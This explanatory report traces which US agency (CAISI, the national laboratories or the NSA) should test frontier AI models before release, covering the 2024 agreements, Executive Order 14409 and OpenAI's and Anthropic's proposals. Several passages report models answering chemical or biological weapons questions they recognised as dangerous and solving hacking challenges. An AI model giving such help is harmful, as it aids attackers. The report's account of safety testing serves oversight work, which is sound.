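# What frontier AI companies have said about which US agency should test their models

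## Which US agencies test frontier AI models, and what did the first agreements say?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build most of them. Before releasing a model, these companies test whether it could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them. This is called pre-deployment testing. Since August 2024 the US government has also done some of this testing, under voluntary agreements with companies. No federal law requires a company to submit a model for testing.

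A small center in the Commerce Department, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the National Security Agency (NSA) could all test frontier AI models. A company's preference among them doesn't show whether it wants testing to be mandatory or would let the tester block a release. The company may well praise an agency's staff and give them early access to a model, but still want to make the final decision on when to release it.

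### Who could do the testing

The Commerce Department's center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency, and has had three names in under three years. It launched in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). It stayed within NIST (NIST, 2025). The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was in use by October 28, 2026, when FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the center as "recently renamed". The likely cause is President Trump's order of September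 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The center offers expertise in measurement. One example of its work is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the testing company Scale AI. The questions concern ambiguous requests, where the same procedure could lead to a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models on the set. The models were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Most of them answered even when they had recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government needs its own tests because models "overfit" to widely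 distributed ones. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to test.

The center leads only unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For the rest, it coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The report also describes doubts about the center's independence from the White House.

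The national laboratories have knowledge that the Commerce center lacks. Some of them, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model could help someone build such a weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and many of the correct answers are classified. Staff who work on unclassified material therefore can't write the test questions or grade the answers. The laboratories are part of the Department of Energy. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump directed the Secretary of Energy, along with defense and intelligence officials, to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

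The NSA is the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its director is to carry out the agency's part of the June memorandum through its AI Security Center. NSA staff collect foreign communications and protect the government's most sensitive networks, so they know a good deal about how skilled attackers work and which flaws are most useful to them. The agency therefore probably has the strongest expertise in the government for judging whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool. But much of what the NSA knows is classified, and a company may find it hard to dispute a result when it can't see how the testers reached it.

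These specialties overlap. The Commerce center also tests hacking ability, and it can borrow people and methods from the other agencies. In practice, the choice is largely about which agency leads the testing and receives the model first, and less about which agencies take part.

### The agreements of August 29, 2024

On August 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described them as the first of their kind between the US government and the AI industry. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to cooperate that is not legally binding.

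Each company was to give AISI access to "major new models" before and after their public release. Testers with early access can find a problem while the company still has time to fix it, and after release they can examine the product that people use and return to it when somebody discovers a new way around its safeguards. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. AISI planned to work closely with the British government's testing body, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

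NIST did not announce any power to delay a release or any duty on the companies to act on the feedback. It also did not define a "major" model or give a minimum period for testing. The memoranda may have been more specific, but the public can't check. A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*) that the agency would not share them because of "commercial sensitivities". The Congressional Research Service later noted that the arrangement did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier company.

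OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement on the social network X, writing that OpenAI thought it "important that this happens at a national level" for many reasons. He was contrasting national with state government. California's legislature had that week passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Altman did not compare AISI with other national bodies, such as the NSA and the national laboratories, so his post was not an endorsement of AISI over them.

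In a statement to the press, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who led its policy work, praised AISI's wide expertise and said the collaboration would use it to test Anthropic's models rigorously before widespread deployment. He did not say that AISI should be the only tester, or that a poor result should stop a release.

In a December 2024 test under this arrangement, AISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly examined OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They had access to o1 before its public release and published a report comparing it with earlier models in three areas: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For the hacking part, AISI's staff gave the model 40 publicly available security challenges, which require the solver to find and exploit a weakness. It solved 45% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. It also solved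 three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved.

The institutes published these results about two weeks after o1 went on sale. OpenAI could learn from the testing before the release, but the public report played no part in the decision to release the model. Because the 40 challenges were public, outsiders could run them on another model and compare the results, but some of the solutions might also have been in a model's training data, which is the weakness Fenkell had in mind. A secret benchmark avoids that problem, but outsiders then have to take the results on trust.

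### The renegotiated agreements

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place after the policy that led to them ended. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. When Lutnick renamed the center that June, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the center kept testing models.

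By May 2026, the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had new terms. That month the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). The department said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and the president's AI action plan.

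It did not explain which clauses had changed, but one can guess from the center's descriptions of its own work. In 2024 AISI wrote broadly of "safety risks". NIST now directs the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign adversaries' models. The new memoranda probably reflect this shift. The basic terms seem to have stayed the same, since Axios reported that the May agreements allow evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and related research.

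### Executive Order 14409

A month later the NSA took a central role in the system. By then Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model able to find thousands of unknown software flaws, and had held back its general release so that about 150 organizations could use a preview to repair their defenses. The White House prepared an executive order on such models. An early version would have given the government 90 days with them, but President Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing because it might slow American companies down. The version he signed on June 2, 2026 reduced the period to 30 days. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called that change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

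Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers testing. It begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning hacking ability. Three cabinet members had 60 days to develop it: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of Defense acting through the NSA's director, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had to consult several White House officials and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, the agency that had signed the 2024 agreements. The benchmark provision does not name the Energy Department, though the three secretaries could bring in "other agencies, as appropriate". The benchmark does not cover biological,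 chemical or nuclear risks.

The next step is to set a threshold on that benchmark. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The order's wording on who decides is slightly awkward. It tells the three secretaries to "determine the threshold", then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Read strictly, this means that the NSA's director sets the threshold, and it leaves open who decides whether a particular model passes it. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray think the NSA's director also designates individual models, and so does Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That is the natural reading, as it is hard to see who else would do it. On either reading, the order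 does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST's director.

The same officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days", subject to conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

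The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the developer releases the model to those trusted partners, which may be before the general public gets it. A company that already gives selected customers a preview would therefore have to give the government access to the model before the preview begins.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. So the NSA can call a model dangerous, but it can't use this order to keep the model off the market. The clause applies only to that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking ability, and suggested that Congress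 consider the voluntary order alongside that episode.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that a company can decline to join the voluntary program but can't refuse the label, since the NSA applies a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. This seems right for a model already on the market, which the NSA can test like any other customer. Before release, the agency would usually need the developer's help to run the benchmark, so the company has more control than Koopman's remark implies. Ropes & Gray also see pressure to take part, because once most companies join a voluntary scheme, one that stays out may look careless, and the scheme can become an expected standard.

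Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. The centers have secure facilities and cleared staff, so the benchmark could stay secret. Using them would take some time, which matters because the whole window is 30 days at most.

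The White House announced on August 3, 2026, that officials had finished the framework on schedule. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date. The next day, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a White House official as saying that talks on the next steps were under way. The details still seem to have been secret two months later. In an analysis dated October 9, the Federation of American Scientists worked from the text of the June order, described the assessments as internal government processes, and called for published criteria for choosing trusted partners because none existed.

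## What did OpenAI and Anthropic ask the White House for in March 2025?

A month after President Trump rescinded Biden's order, AISI looked close to collapse, and Fortune (2025) described it as "effectively done for". Its director left in early February 2025, and its staff were not included in that month's AI summit in Paris. On February 19, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its employees, which would gut AISI. Michael Kratsios, the nominee to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, promised only to "assess the AISI and help chart the best path forward", according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

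His future office was already collecting advice for an AI Action Plan, which the president had ordered on January 23. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited anyone to submit up to 15 pages by March 15. It listed about twenty topics, including safety standards and national security, but did not mention AISI. It also said Biden's order had hampered innovation with "burdensome government requirements". A company that wanted AISI to survive therefore had to raise the subject itself, with officials who had just criticized the policy behind it.

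### OpenAI's exchange

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the company's submission on March 13. He put the testing proposal under the heading of preemption, where federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year, and Lehane argued that differing state laws would slow American companies while China caught up.

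Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee it in coordination with the White House's AI czar, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". The proposal commits OpenAI to Commerce but only tentatively to the institute, and "reimagining" could mean keeping very little of it. The partnership would give companies a single "front door" to experts across the national security agencies. The NSA or a national laboratory could still examine a model, but the company would deal with Commerce first. Some of the testing might happen at the NSA or a laboratory, since Lehane suggested testing facilities "on the secure premises of federal agencies", without naming any.

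Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they had learned and giving access to their models "where appropriate". Officials could then keep up with new risks and abilities, compare American models with foreign ones, and coordinate technical standards for testing. Lehane did not say whether companies would hand over a model before its release, how long the testers would have it, or what would happen if they found something dangerous.

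Lehane was more specific about what companies would get in return. The government would give them tools and classified intelligence about threats, including Chinese economic espionage. That intelligence would help them protect their models from theft, and they can't buy it elsewhere. They would also get easier routes to government contracts, including national security work, and strong protection for any information they shared. The largest benefit was "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was California's SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed that bill in 2024, so OpenAI was mainly seeking protection from laws that states might pass later.

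The White House could not grant preemption by itself. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that it "will require an act of Congress". President Trump later announced an executive order to preempt state AI laws, and the National Law Review suggested that OpenAI might already have undermined the order's legal foundation with that footnote.

In interviews that week, Lehane sounded more definite about AISI. He told Bloomberg, in a story that Insurance Journal republished, that the institute could be the main point of contact between government and industry. Part of the incentive for companies, he said, should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) also described a "reimagined" AISI testing models in return for protection from state laws. It reported that in May 2023 Altman had asked Congress for independent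 audits and an AI licensing agency, which could normally refuse a license. Less than two years later, OpenAI was proposing cooperation that a company could decline.

### Anthropic's requests

Anthropic (2025) had sent its submission a week earlier, on March 6, and put government testing first among its recommendations. It wanted the federal government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, whether American or foreign.

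Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the Commerce Department and build on its agreements with companies, including the one Anthropic signed in August 2024. It said NIST should work with developers to create tests for national security risks and a protocol for running them systematically, in consultation with the intelligence community and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Anthropic did not name the Energy Department in this recommendation, but it did include "other relevant agencies".

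The government can't put classified test questions to a model on a company's ordinary servers, so it needs computers that are cleared for secret material and powerful enough to run a frontier model. Anthropic asked for such classified computing, both in the cloud and on the government's own premises. It also wanted a federal team with expertise in AI and national security to look for vulnerabilities and assess models already in use.

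As evidence of the need, Anthropic cited its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. Anthropic said it had found "concerning improvements" in the model's ability to help with some aspects of biological weapons development in its own tests, and had confirmed them in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. The submission gives no scores, and its footnote on the joint exercises leads to the June 2024 announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It therefore doesn't show how large the improvement was or what the institutes contributed.

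The case for testing foreign models rested on R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released earlier that year for anyone to download. In Anthropic's early tests, R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct security threat, but a more capable model could have equally weak safeguards. AISI's agreements with American companies would not give it early access to such a foreign model, so its testers would have to work fast after the release.

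Anthropic also went further than OpenAI by cautiously supporting mandatory testing. It wrote that if evidence appeared that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers including Anthropic should be "required" to test for them. It said the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence. Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, and its wording would let a company run the required tests itself. One could also ask why its finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't already count as such evidence. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, fairly described the submission as encouraging some steps against AI risks, "though nothing particularly stringent".

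In a separate part of its submission, on protecting AI companies from theft, Anthropic asked for a study by the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The study would examine what advanced security measures might become appropriate for "highly agentic" models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. It would cover how to secure and control models, and Anthropic did not propose in this request that either office test them before release. In the same part, Anthropic asked for classified channels to share threat intelligence and for faster security clearances. OpenAI also wanted threat intelligence, but as part of its exchange.

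### What each company would give and get

Both companies wanted the Commerce Department to lead testing, with the national security agencies contributing their expertise. Both already worked with the department's AI Safety Institute (AISI). Anthropic asked the administration to keep the institute, while OpenAI would apparently have accepted another Commerce office. Neither company's testing proposal would have let the government block a model's release.

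OpenAI and Anthropic differed most on what companies should get in return for cooperating with testing. Anthropic's requests would have required federal money and staff, but it did not ask for relief from state laws in exchange. OpenAI did, and its proposal would have taken away much of the states' authority over frontier models. The government would have gained little that was new, because OpenAI and most other leading companies had already promised this kind of testing under Biden. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) notes these earlier promises.

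The main objection to OpenAI's proposed exchange is that it would remove state rules without putting federal ones in their place. If a state made developers liable for damage from their largest models, as SB 1047 would have done, a company could escape that liability by joining the partnership, and the only federal replacement would be voluntary cooperation. Nguyen (2025) made this point in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* and quoted Dean Ball, then a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center, saying of the proposal, "it confuses me a little bit". OpenAI did not respond to Nguyen's request for comment.

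In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the proposal "completely incoherent" and read it as a request for exemption from all liability. That reading goes beyond Lehane's wording, which would preempt only state rules on "frontier model security". But Lehane invited it by opening with relief from all 781 bills. State bills at the time also covered political deception and fake intimate images, and it would be odd to exempt a company from those because it agreed to let AISI test its models for hacking ability.

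Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who leads an AI practice, defended OpenAI's request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He argued that companies could face 50 different safety standards and reporting requirements, and that states are poorly equipped to regulate a technology so closely tied to national security. He suggested that Congress could limit preemption to the training, testing and deployment of frontier models, and leave states free to regulate uses such as screening job applicants. Tech Policy Press quoted Altman telling a Senate hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of regulation.

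These are good arguments for having one set of rules, but they don't show that voluntary testing could replace those rules. A better defense might be that OpenAI wanted the legal protection to go to "participating companies", so a company that stopped cooperating would presumably lose it. That would give the partnership more force than "voluntary" suggests. But Lehane proposed no minimum level of access, so a company might have qualified by sharing very little. In 2026, OpenAI called for a national framework that would build on state laws, which partly answers the objection.

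### What the AI Action Plan assigned

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after AISI had become CAISI. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI would work with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would also lead evaluations of adversaries' models, including checks for back doors (hidden ways to control or get into a system).

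Other agencies had supporting roles:

| Agency | Role in the plan |
|---|---|
| National security agencies | Help CAISI build and update its security tests |
| Energy Department | Fund secure test sites with the National Science Foundation, and help NIST develop the science of evaluation |
| Defense and Homeland Security | Work with CAISI and the intelligence community to help developers protect their technology |
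| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Publish a standard for AI assurance in the intelligence agencies, in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI |

The plan also recommended recruiting leading AI researchers to several of these agencies and to CAISI. It did not name the NSA, which Executive Order 14409 gave the central role less than a year later.

This choice of agency was close to what both companies had requested. Their influence on it is hard to judge because others had asked for the same thing. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wanted to preserve AISI, according to a survey of the submissions by Just Security, an online policy journal. The center argued that without federal standards from the institute, states would write more rules of their own.

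The plan did not require developers to submit models and gave CAISI no power over releases. It also did not grant the preemption of state AI laws that OpenAI had requested. It said that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive. A state could therefore keep a frontier safety law, though it might lose some funding.

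Anthropic responded on the day the plan came out. It was glad that the plan affirmed CAISI's work on evaluating frontier models, and it urged the administration to keep investing in the center and to focus on the most acute national security risks. It also said that leading developers should have to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities, and that it would have liked the plan to do more on this. Such a requirement would let outsiders check a company's claims, but it would not give the government a say over a release.

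Anthropic preferred a single national standard for this reporting and shared the administration's concern about a patchwork of state laws. But it opposed barring states from protecting their citizens against powerful AI systems if the federal government failed to act. It had already called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument".

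## What have OpenAI and Anthropic proposed since the NSA was given a central role in 2026?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put CAISI in charge of national security testing, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had asked. On June 2, 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the central role to the NSA instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that attributed the change to officials who wanted this work to stay with the traditional security agencies. Within eight days, both companies had published plans for a stricter system than the order's. OpenAI wanted CAISI back in the lead. Anthropic described what a government agency should do about dangerous models but did not say which agency.

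### OpenAI's plan for CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dated June 2, 2026, proposes making CAISI the federal government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". It calls for a law that would make the center permanent and give it funding and clear powers, so a Commerce secretary could no longer reshape it alone. CAISI's director would report directly to the Commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official, which would remove a layer of management because CAISI was part of NIST.

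National security and scientific agencies would support CAISI's evaluations and immediately lend it staff and data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NSA specialists could therefore still take part, but CAISI would run the tests. CAISI would also get access to classified computers powerful enough to run a frontier model, either its own or those of other agencies and commercial providers.

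Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. Its staff would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. A later version would need a new evaluation only if it crossed a set threshold. CAISI could recommend changes, but OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

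CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a deadline set in law. If it ran late because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies can reasonably object to waiting indefinitely for an understaffed office, but on $10 million a year CAISI might often miss the deadline, and a company could then comply with the law without a finished test. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. OpenAI asked for "sufficient funding" without suggesting a sum. It also did not say how long an evaluation should take or who would decide that CAISI was ready for mandatory testing.

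The plan would also put some commercial pressure on developers. Federal agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A company that released a model after a missed deadline might therefore have to go without government customers until the model had been evaluated.

Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. For these, OpenAI proposed periodic assessments by outside organizations that CAISI would certify. Early assessments would examine progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

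### What changed since 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, it wanted Congress to require testing, but only after CAISI had grown. Neither proposal would have let the government stop a release.

OpenAI also changed its position on liability. In 2025 it asked for legal protection in return for cooperating. In 2026 it wrote that companies should stay accountable for severe harms, without "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protections, but OpenAI has still clearly retreated from its 2025 request.

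OpenAI still wanted preemption, but it now proposed to base the federal rules on three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and then override state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. States would lose their authority over frontier safety, but binding federal rules would replace it, which answers much of the criticism of the 2025 proposal.

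In a critique of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the "comprehensive federal framework in place", but did not say whether that includes a CAISI able to do mandatory testing. If it doesn't, states could lose their powers well before testing begins, because Congress can override state laws in a day and a competent testing center takes years to build.

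### OpenAI's support for the order

OpenAI praised the White House's order and did not present its own plan as opposition to it. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the post that introduced the plan, called the order "another important step forward", and Altman wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right".

Lehane was more open about the disagreement, telling Politico that OpenAI was pleased with the order but would try to persuade President Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). He said CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" the job needs and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already built a close relationship with it. SiliconANGLE described this as a choice between civilian scientific regulators and the NSA. Lehane also worried that companies might not know how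 closely the NSA would examine their models. He asked, "When do you hit the capability threshold?" and called for criteria, but the order makes that threshold classified.

These statements support the order but do not promise the NSA access to any particular model. OpenAI's conduct later that month is better evidence of cooperation. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that OpenAI said it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. The White House had not yet finished the order's testing framework, so OpenAI was responding to a direct request.

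### Anthropic's independent evaluators

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework on June 10. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes. He wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which testing would be mandatory and the government could block or reverse a release. He welcomed Executive Order 14409 as an incremental step toward a larger government role, but wanted to go further.

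The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

The developers would run their own tests and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to start using at least one qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The company would give the evaluator the unredacted report, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims, especially about the level of risk. The company could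 protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from publishing criticism.

A company could still look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on money from the company it was examining.

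Anthropic saw private evaluators partly as a way to start before the government was ready. It wrote that a government agency would "ideally" be able to do their work, both testing capabilities and judging overall risk. Government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace the private ones.

The framework does not name the government body that would receive reports and enforce the rules, calling it only the "Agency". In a later part on defending against cyberattacks, Anthropic proposed that "the national AI safety institute or equivalent body" maintain tests of hacking ability, in partnership with the intelligence community and the national laboratories. In the United States, CAISI fits that description best. But this passage is about tracking what models can do, and it does not make the same body responsible for enforcement.

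On its *Policy* page, Anthropic says it has advocated for "well-funded teams" inside NIST and that it already submits its systems to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before release. This public support for testing at NIST doesn't show whether Anthropic wants the "Agency" in the framework to be NIST, the NSA or a new regulator, and the framework doesn't explain why the agency is unnamed.

### How Anthropic would let the government block a model

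Anthropic went further than OpenAI on the government's power over releases. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offered legislators a set of options. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

Under the main option, the agency would review a company's reports and the independent evaluation, and could act on four grounds:

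- The company had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the company had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on a model already in use. The framework requires companies to engage evaluators "regularly", but does not clearly require an outside evaluation before each release. A dangerous model could therefore reach the public before the agency had grounds to act, unless the company's own assessment had revealed the danger.

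Anthropic also listed ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to sue and let a court impose the penalty, though temporary measures would be available when a catastrophe was imminent. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. Another option would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on "its own assessment of risk".

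That last limit is hard to reconcile with a government evaluator. If the agency took over the independent evaluation, its own judgment of the risk would become one of the listed grounds for blocking a model. Congress could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different agencies, for example by having CAISI evaluate models and another body enforce the rules. Anthropic did not discuss such a division.

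The framework is also stricter than OpenAI's blueprint on state laws and liability. It says Congress should preempt state law only after enacting rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and only on the specific matters those rules cover. Complying with those rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under other laws.

### The request to test in America first

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report recounted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The request did not settle which US agency should lead the testing.

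Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK institute, and said it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. What OpenAI did is less clear, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg.

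The request conflicted with what both companies had said they wanted. OpenAI's blueprint would leave companies free to share models with outside testers "before or alongside CAISI review", because OpenAI did not want a single gatekeeper. Anthropic's policy page describes testing by the UK institute as part of the company's normal practice. But when the White House made the request, Anthropic seems to have put the American government's wishes first.

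The administration reversed its request within weeks, according to an October 11 Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with the institute before release.

### The November proposals

On November 30, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which listed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of development. His outline does not assign the testing to CAISI, the NSA or any other existing agency. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access much like an employee's. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly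 reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

OpenAI made a proposal about pace at the same time as Amodei, and Mowshowitz (2026) discussed both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. As reported, the proposal did not change OpenAI's June choice of CAISI.

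### Civilian or classified testing?

The best argument for having the NSA test models is its expertise in hacking, much of which is classified. OpenAI partly concedes this by proposing to give CAISI classified computers and staff from the security agencies. Those agencies might be slow to lend their best people, so the NSA could probably start serious hacking tests sooner than CAISI. But both companies also want tests for biological weapons and loss of control, where the NSA has no obvious advantage. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may have its own uses for a model that finds unknown security flaws, which is a reason not to make it the only tester.

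Dean Ball, the policy researcher who had found OpenAI's 2025 exchange confusing, sees civilian and mostly unclassified testing as protection against a licensing regime. A company that can't check a secret test may have to accept whatever officials ask, so voluntary testing can start to work like a license. When the White House withheld its testing framework in August, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly complained about "secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

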